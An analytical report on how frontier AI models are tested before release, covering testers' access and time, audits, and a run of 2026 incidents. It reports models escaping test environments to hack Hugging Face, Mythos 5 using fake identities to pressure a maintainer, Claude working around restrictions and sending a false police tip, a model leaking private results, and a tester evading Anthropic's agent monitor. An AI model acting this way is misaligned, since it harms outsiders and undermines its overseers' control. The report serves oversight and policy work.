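| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 tries on hacking tasks; 50 in tests for deception | In tests on hacking, AI research and deception | None listed |
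| Meta, Llama 4; xAI, Grok-4; DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The labs' scores are hard to compare because the labs allowed different numbers of tries. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try would succeed at least once about 41% of the time with 5 tries, 72% with 12 and 99% with 50. Someone who saw only the final percentages could easily conclude that the third lab's model was the most dangerous.

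Testers must also choose how to divide a model's running time between attempts. For its tests on AI research, Google DeepMind reported running the model either 43 times for 45 minutes each or 16 times for two hours each. Both come to about 32 hours, so comparing them shows whether the model does better with many short attempts or fewer long ones. A lab that tried only one of these options could underestimate the model, even with the same total running time.

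Anthropic also reported rewriting its prompts after studying the cases where the model failed, which is close to the process the Network later recommended. But readers can tell little about how hard a lab tried from a list of methods, because a team could truthfully report "prompt engineering" whether it rewrote a prompt once or spent a month on it. They would learn more from the number of prompts tried, the computing budget, and whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped.

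"Not Mentioned" means only that the institute found no description of elicitation, and a lab may do work that it doesn't publish. Even the code's safety chapter, which xAI had signed, only requires labs to publish summaries. The comparison also covers models from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. It shows that three leading labs were using many of the techniques in Appendix 3 within months of its publication, but it can't show whether they tried hard enough to meet the standard.

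## What outside testers are given: access, time and independence

Outside testers can check how hard a lab tried only if the lab lets them. "External testing" could mean a biologist using a chat window for three days, or a team working in the lab's offices with access to its internal systems. The test's value depends largely on what the testers can see, how long they have, and whether the lab can stop them from reporting what they find.

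The EU Code makes outside testing the default, unless a lab can't find qualified testers or its model is at least as safe as a suitable older one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) leaves much more to the labs. It describes what the Forum's members do or have considered, and says that it isn't prescribing standards.

The Forum's report gives three reasons for bringing in outsiders: to confirm the lab's own work, to test the model with different methods, and to supply expertise the lab lacks. Outsiders who repeat a lab's test need its exact prompts and scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, while those who review the lab's reasoning may need only documents. So readers can't assume that a "third-party assessment" means anyone outside the company used the model. The Forum also accepts that a lab's own staff could do some open-ended testing if they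 are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests. The EU Code calls for external evaluators, so these employees wouldn't count.

### What testers can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the answers but can't look inside the model. Even this access can be fairly generous, because the lab may switch off its filters, supply a helpful-only version and show the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers behind each answer and lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data. With white-box access, testers can also read and change the model's internal activity.

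Seeing the probabilities behind an answer is especially useful for studying rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But a language model writes in small fragments and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, so a tester who can see those probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of the whole answer. If the dangerous answer consists of four fragments, each with a probability of 0.1, the tester can calculate from a single pass that its probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. This works only for an exact wording that the tester already has in mind, and the model may have many other ways of giving the same help.

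Testers also need information about the model. At the low end, a lab may only answer yes or no to questions about its own results. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal ones. At the high end, testers get full internal reports and transcripts, which they can search for mistakes. Charnock and colleagues combine the two kinds of access into three levels.

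| Level | Access to the model | Information from the lab | When it might be suitable | Matching term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

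The match in the last column is the researchers' own reading, since the code asks for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. If that reading is right, outside testers of frontier models often get less access than the code calls for. The code often expects at least the state of the art, but testers often get only black-box access.

The Forum says labs should provide only the minimum information necessary and protect things like training data and model weights. AEF-1, a standard from a group of outside testers called the AI Evaluator Forum, calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the tester is evaluating. The two standards could amount to the same thing, but much depends on who decides what is needed, because a lab may not know what a tester will need, and a tester can't ask for a document without knowing that it exists.

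Labs have good reasons to be careful about granting access. Someone with grey-box access may work out details of a model's size and design from its probabilities, and a helpful-only model could help a dishonest tester with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues reply that labs can offer much of this access through a controlled interface, which keeps the weights on the company's servers, and can log what testers do. That seems reasonable for most grey-box methods, but it is less convincing for full white-box access, where the researchers themselves see the greatest security risks.

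### How long they have

AEF-1 says that outside testers often need at least 20 business days for substantially new systems, in line with the EU Code's minimum for most tests. The Frontier Model Forum's report gives no figure.

Testers usually get less. A compilation by miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, includes these periods.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported testing period |
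|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
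| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI (now CAISSI) | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI (now CAISSI) | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, produced most of the compilation. The human editor made spot checks and corrections, but individual entries may still be wrong. Charnock and colleagues also report that testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two figures for o3 may not conflict either, since 15 working days make three weeks. A bigger problem is that labs often don't disclose how long testers had, and the undisclosed periods could be longer or shorter than the disclosed ones.

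None of the listed tests lasted 20 working days, the period the code calls appropriate in most cases. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release, and spent about three weeks on the evaluation. The shortest test was AISI's of Claude Opus 4.6, which lasted three days. That doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic broke the code, since the code allows for exceptions and the company may have relied on other testers who had longer.

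OpenAI gave outsiders more time with some earlier models. It began recruiting experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, and red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before launch. But those experts were testing a series of unfinished models, so the longer periods don't by themselves show that testing time has fallen sharply.

Short access periods cut testing time disproportionately because testers must first set up the model. If they need three working days to connect it to their tools and fix the bugs, five days of access leaves two for testing, while 20 days leaves 17. Four times the access therefore gives them more than eight times the testing time. With only a few days, testers mostly have to reuse existing tests.

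Sometimes outside testers can't reach a conclusion. Apollo Research received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before Anthropic released the model. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, and decided not to give a formal assessment. To its credit, Anthropic reported this in the system card.

Labs object that longer testing can delay a release and takes up staff time. They can also point out that a model may change a lot in the last 20 working days before release, so outsiders may test a version the public never gets. Testers could avoid much of the delay by starting on earlier versions while the lab finishes the model, then repeating the most important tests on the final one. This would mean more work for both sides, but a lab that is confident the model won't change much has little reason to refuse.

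### Who pays and who can hold findings back

Governments fund AISI and its American counterpart, so they don't rely on labs for income, but they still need labs to give them access to models. By May 2026 the American centre, then still called CAISI, had testing agreements with five labs and had completed more than 40 evaluations. That count is weak evidence of thoroughness, because an evaluation could be as short as the week CAISI had with Claude Opus 4.5.

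Private testers may have financial ties to the labs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described weeks of work by Microsoft's AI red team, which involved more than 70 experts. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen notes. Its experts may well have found serious problems, but Microsoft would lose money if those problems made the product fail.

The AI Evaluator Forum has set minimum conditions for testers who work inside labs. These testers should keep full editorial control of their reports, disclose conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the lab, and never accept pay that depends on the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adopts these conditions and discusses how much of a report a lab should be able to remove.

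Contracts differ widely in how much control they give labs over what testers publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. Even so, METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an incident at OpenAI that summer, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

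Labs have a legitimate interest in hiding security flaws and trade secrets, but a broad right to redact can also let them hide embarrassing results. An exit clause goes further by letting a lab block an entire report. If outsiders complete ten assessments, four of them unfavourable, and labs block three of those four, the public sees seven reports, of which only one is bad. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a contract with an exit clause could still require the lab to disclose that the assessment took place. Readers would then know that three reports were missing.

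### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies, because even perfect access to a model wouldn't show a tester whether the lab stores it securely or ignores its own safety staff. Auditors would check whether a lab's safety and security claims are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would need to interview staff and see information such as governance records and how the company uses its computing power.

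The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. They are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

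Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, so most labs would have to improve just to reach the lowest level.

They want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. If an auditor approves a lab's safeguards and the lab then gives the model new tools, the old conclusion may no longer hold. A test before release, however long, can't account for later changes on its own.

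Payment is a harder problem because a company that pays for its own audit can hire a more lenient auditor next time, and auditors know it. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also say that other ways of paying auditors need urgent study.

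Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain from more demand for outside assessment, but these authors also know better than most what labs currently keep from them. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which should create some of that demand whatever labs think of the proposal.

### Testers inside the lab

In an "embedded" assessment, outsiders work in the lab's offices with access similar to an employee's. METR carried out the first one at a frontier lab in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

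The METR tester found that changing a single software setting made an agent's activity appear to come from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the monitor ignored it. METR called some of the flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Another bug left subagents (agents started by other agents) unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours of METR finding it.

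METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring is strong evidence that outsiders working inside a lab can find problems they would probably miss through an ordinary interface. It is weaker evidence of how well the whole company was protected, because METR looked at only part of the monitoring. METR also made only one visit, and its public report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix the flaws.

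METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI in July and August 2026 shows that outside testers need more than on-site access. They wanted to know why OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI first agreed to two days on site, then extended this to six so that the investigators could clear up questions about their early drafts. It also gave them a fuller set of transcripts when they asked. But they couldn't send prompts to the model involved, which even the most basic black-box tester can do, and they had no direct access to infrastructure data.

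The investigators also had far too much to read, including about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. At ten seconds per entry, one person would need more than 400 eight-hour days to read the message board alone. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, more than most outside testers could afford.

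Charnock and colleagues recommend giving outside testers a permanent presence instead of short visits. Testers would get the same access as the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and the lab would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request. The testers would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The lab could redact sensitive details, but not findings that merely made it look bad. If managers ignored a serious concern, the testers could take it to the board.

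Other industries already do something similar. For example, the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. But those inspectors have legal authority, whereas a lab could end a voluntary arrangement when it became inconvenient.

The most obvious objection is that testers working in a lab's office will pick up secrets, perhaps by overhearing a conversation. Labs can limit this with company laptops, activity logs, separate rooms and a waiting period before a tester can join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, a tester could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a competitor. This is persuasive for any one tester, but each one still adds to the number of people who know the lab's secrets.

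The legal objection is harder to answer. A court might order testers to hand over their findings, as a US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A lab that invites scrutiny could therefore create evidence against itself that a more secretive competitor would not. Charnock and colleagues suggest procedures for handling court orders, but largely accept that labs will have to bear this risk, since the purpose of testing is to find problems. If so, voluntary schemes will tend to attract the labs with the least to hide, which is an argument for making the schemes compulsory.

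Staying at the lab for a long time could also weaken the testers' independence, because people find it harder to criticise colleagues they see every day. Rotating testers regularly would help, but each new tester would have to learn the lab's systems, and few people are qualified. A partial solution is to have the findings reviewed by staff from the testers' organisation who don't work at the lab.

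Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting outside testers with ongoing access, and Sam Altman then promised them employee-like access at OpenAI. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a deal with METR that covers office space, hardware and internal tools, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR, except for a few categories such as the internal designs of its models. OpenAI said it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

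### When a government controls access

A third party may object to testing that a lab and a tester have agreed on. Politico reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

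A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This concern is sensible if a model can find unknown flaws in American software. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the US had already finished its security work for that model or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

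By then, AISI had already gone without access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had made it available only to a group of US organisations. Mint suggests Anthropic limited access because of the White House's request, which fits the timing, but Anthropic didn't publicly give that as its reason. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, stressed to a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

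Even a short American review could leave Britain's AISI with little time. If a lab finished a model six weeks before its planned release and the US took 30 days, AISI would have at most 12 calendar days. The lab could delay the release, but AISI's voluntary agreements don't seem to require it to.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that month that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, The Indian Express reported. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request didn't mention Google, so his statement doesn't show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident about future access, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about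 the permanence of any outcome".

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked to see their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with that person. In a 9 October statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described.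 It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

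Wang, by contrast, says the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. She says OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Three people could have broken three different rules, so the differing reasons aren't proof that OpenAI made them up. Many people use disappearing messages for privacy, even though they look suspicious. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing its evidence. But a company that had punished people for being too open with outsiders would probably deny it in much the same words.

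The dispute also concerns model architecture, which testers may need to know about. Architecture is among the secrets a lab most wants to keep from its competitors, and Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes it too. But it can affect whether anyone can monitor a model. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI had changed its design so that models can think for longer before writing each fragment of their reasoning. This may leave less written reasoning for a monitor to read. A tester who doesn't know about such a change could easily trust the written reasoning too much.

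In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside testers, ensure that people can still monitor its models, and support open discussion with other safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. Written rules would be more convincing, because an employee who gets a question from METR could look up whether it is safe to answer.

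## Dangers that arise before release

Outside testers usually get a model in the last few weeks before its release. By then the lab has already trained the model, stored it, run it through many tests and often let employees work with it. Things can go wrong at any of these points, so testing just before release can come too late.

### METR's argument

METR made this case in January 2025. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* starts from products such as cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger the people who use them. Testing them just before they go on sale works fairly well, because few people can get hurt before then. The argument that AI is different runs roughly like this:

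1. A test timed to public release can prevent only the harms that would start at or after release.
2. A powerful model can do serious harm earlier, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody gave it.
3. These harms can fall on the public, who may not even know that the model exists.
4. Labs should therefore test earlier, and shouldn't treat an unreleased model as safe.

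The first step needs a small qualification, because a lab that discovers a dangerous ability just before release can still tighten security around the model. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which covers three quite different dangers.

A model is at risk of theft as soon as it is trained. METR points out that training is harder to undo than release. A lab can take a model offline or tell its staff to stop using it, but someone can still steal the weights unless the lab protects them well. Tests show how much protection the model needs but don't prevent theft, and the lab should have that protection ready before training ends. METR therefore wants labs to forecast a model's abilities and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle.

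Employees could misuse a model once they have access to it. Researchers often work with helpful-only versions, which a malicious employee could use for a cyberattack (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*). Testing the model before staff get it would at least help the lab decide whom to trust with it. METR gives no example of theft or insider misuse, so this part of the argument depends on how likely they seem.

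The third danger, a model acting on its own, was probably the most speculative in early 2025 but now has the most evidence. Such a model could also tamper with the code a lab uses to test its next model. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code, and Transformer describes how a model could quietly sabotage research by altering a few numbers or burying an inconvenient result.

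### The case for testing at release

Defenders of release testing can point to the number of users. If one person in 100,000 would try to do serious harm with a model, a lab should expect 0.02 such people among 2,000 employees, or most likely none, and 1,000 among 100 million users. Employees may have a version with fewer safeguards, but this would have to make each of them vastly more dangerous to outweigh the difference in numbers. The comparison doesn't cover theft of the model or harm it causes by acting on its own.

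Release is also easier to check than internal use, because it has a date and anyone can see whether the lab published a system card. Internal use often starts gradually, with one researcher, then a team, then most of the company, so a lab could postpone a test by arguing that "real" internal use hasn't begun. California's SB 53 leaves room for this argument because it requires large developers to review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively internally" but doesn't specify how much use is extensive.

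SB 53 also requires these developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, where a single science adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but legislators dropped that provision after companies objected. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, told Transformer that outsiders have no way to know what the reports contain.

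METR accepts much of this. It says that testing before release is probably necessary and that labs should keep doing it, but that they neglect the other measures. The two views therefore differ mainly on what labs should prioritize next.

| When | What the lab can check | Main danger at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts of the model's abilities; security for its weights | Building a model that the lab can't protect or control |
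| During training | Abilities and behaviour of early versions; containment | Theft; harmful actions during training and tests |
| Before wide internal use | Dangerous abilities, given the tools staff will connect | Misuse by insiders; harmful actions during ordinary work |
| Before release | The finished model and its safeguards | Misuse by the public |

METR wants checks at all of these points, and at minimum a test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from the public would do most of the testing just before release, when testers can examine nearly the same model that users will get.

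Labs' own policies already covered part of the period before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists tests before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples of when labs schedule testing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. Tying safeguards to capability is a sensible way to save effort on weaker models, but it assumes that a model below the Critical level can't do much damage inside the lab.

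### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out complex cyberattacks. Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, all with reduced safeguards. Cheating on a test usually only spoils the score, but these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for secret information that would help them pass.

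The intruder moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. As of 20 July it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' data, but it was still investigating.

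Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had already suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. OpenAI first treated the event mainly as a security problem but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developers didn't intend) to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in primarily to a research model used only within the company.

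The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence for METR's claim that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but much weaker evidence for testing earlier, because the harm came from a test. A lab that responds to METR's argument by running more hacking tests on unfinished models, without first improving its containment and monitoring, could easily increase the risk to outsiders.

Another OpenAI incident better supports the argument for earlier checks. On 20 July the company disclosed that an unreleased model had posted its benchmark results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model, though no law required it to, and gave it back to employees after improving its safeguards. But Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after publicly celebrating the model's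 skill at mathematics.

AISI had its own incident days later. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one hacking evaluation 122 times on seven frontier models to compare a new simulated network with an older one. AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access and switched off some safeguards, so they could reach real targets without having to escape the test environment. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that in 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

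In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI noticed unusual activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, although some of the agents' actions may have gone unnoticed for a day or more. It disclosed the incident on 4 August. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm but was still serious.

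Each lab had already released its model to at least some outsiders. The conditions of a test can therefore matter more to outsiders than whether the lab has released the model.

AISI later recreated the situation in simulations to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

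This makes it harder to excuse bad behaviour in a test by saying the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since the model may also believe it is in a simulation when it isn't.

Prompted by the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic also reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environment, which was supposed to be sealed. The prompt said that Claude had no internet access, so at first Claude had good reason to think that everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

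The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research prototype stopped on its own, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Three cases are far too few to show that newer models are safer.

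Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while AISI's agents acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The exact ratio means little because the two figures come from different models and tasks, and AISI also counted actions less serious than break-ins. But AISI's decision to allow live internet access probably contributed to the gap. Labs also run so many tests that even a failure rate of one in 47,000 will produce real incidents.

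On 9 October Anthropic reported a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and while Anthropic's staff were using it. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

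### Guidance for tests that go wrong

The first US government guidance on such incidents came out a week later, on 16 October. The White House's AI Action Plan had recommended work on AI incident response in July 2025, and NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, as ExecutiveGov reports. For the guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA also drew on CAISI's experience of running secure tests and on feedback from a NIST consortium.

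The guidance covers control incidents, in which an agent significantly breaches its operator's controls without being instructed to, and "near-misses", which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but don't become one. The Hugging Face case was both a control incident, which originates with an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system. OpenAI had told its models to carry out attacks, but not on Hugging Face, so their actions still counted as uninstructed.

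Other cases are less clear. If an agent finds an open route to the internet and a monitor stops it before it does anything, that is probably a near-miss. The false police tip was certainly uninstructed, but people could disagree about whether it was "significant". The definition also covers unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the misuse of physical equipment, as well as hacking.

The ten practices follow five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. For example, a lab preparing to test a new agent's hacking skills gives the agent only the access it needs, preferably on machines that the lab will use once and discard. The lab assumes that the agent will often find any mistakes in the set-up. It also assesses the risk, and starts the test only when senior leaders are satisfied. One assessment can cover several runs, according to the National Law Review, so leaders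 don't have to approve every test separately.

Before the test, the lab should attack its own monitors to see whether they fail. During the test, it watches the agent's reasoning and actions as well as the network. It blocks the agent's access to the monitors and their logs, and plants "canaries", which are tripwires that reveal when an agent is outside its permitted area.

If something goes wrong, the lab shuts the agent down, pauses similar ones, and cancels any credentials the agent obtained. It keeps the model's weights and the logs so investigators can work out what happened. People verify the key facts, and the lab cross-checks them with models from a different family, since a model closely related to the one under investigation might share its faults.

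Recovery means rebuilding from clean copies and checking that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, a careless correction could teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it, so the agencies advise labs to plan for this as well.

In the last stage, the lab notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised and makes any legally required reports. The agencies also ask it to voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and with the public as early as feasible where appropriate, The Vanguard USA reports.

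The rule about senior leaders makes it hard for a lab to blame a junior engineer for a reckless test. But the agencies set no maximum level of risk, and a lab's leaders usually want the test finished and the model released. The practices partly make up for this by recommending that outside auditors assess the controls, though this advice is voluntary, like the rest of the document.

Reporting is probably the weakest part. OpenAI could easily have argued that its ten-week wait to report the GitHub incident met the standard of "as early as feasible", and state law adds little. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, concluded that even the Hugging Face break-in apparently wouldn't be reportable under California, New York or Illinois law. A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

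AISI's 12 October statement on best practice for frontier development is broader than the American document and covers what labs and governments still have to work out. The American document is more useful to a lab that is about to run a test, because it gives instructions. Labs may also have to deal with problems during development before a guide to incidents is available.

AISI had also changed its own tests by then. On 1 October it published an update on the security of its evaluations and the work that remained. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and it has worked on isolation and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It may need these safeguards soon, because in September it found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models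 did, though only in simulations.

### What the labs changed

OpenAI started making changes well before the October guidance. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let work resume case by case. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical hacking ability, and paused internal work on it. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

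These pauses were expensive, so they are better evidence of a real change than a new policy document would be. The 2025 framework also worked more or less as written, since a finding about Critical ability led to stricter controls during development. OpenAI said the changes weren't solely a response to the break-in, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

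OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. Automated systems look for signs of trouble inside the model and in its actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after a concern surfaces.

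An alert within an hour would have been soon enough in the July Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident through its new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it built the system, so this was a fairly easy test. A faster agent might also do its damage within an hour.

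On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet despite the new restrictions. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The monitoring worked in an unplanned incident, but the containment failed again after weeks of repairs, which supports OpenAI's decision not to rely on containment alone.

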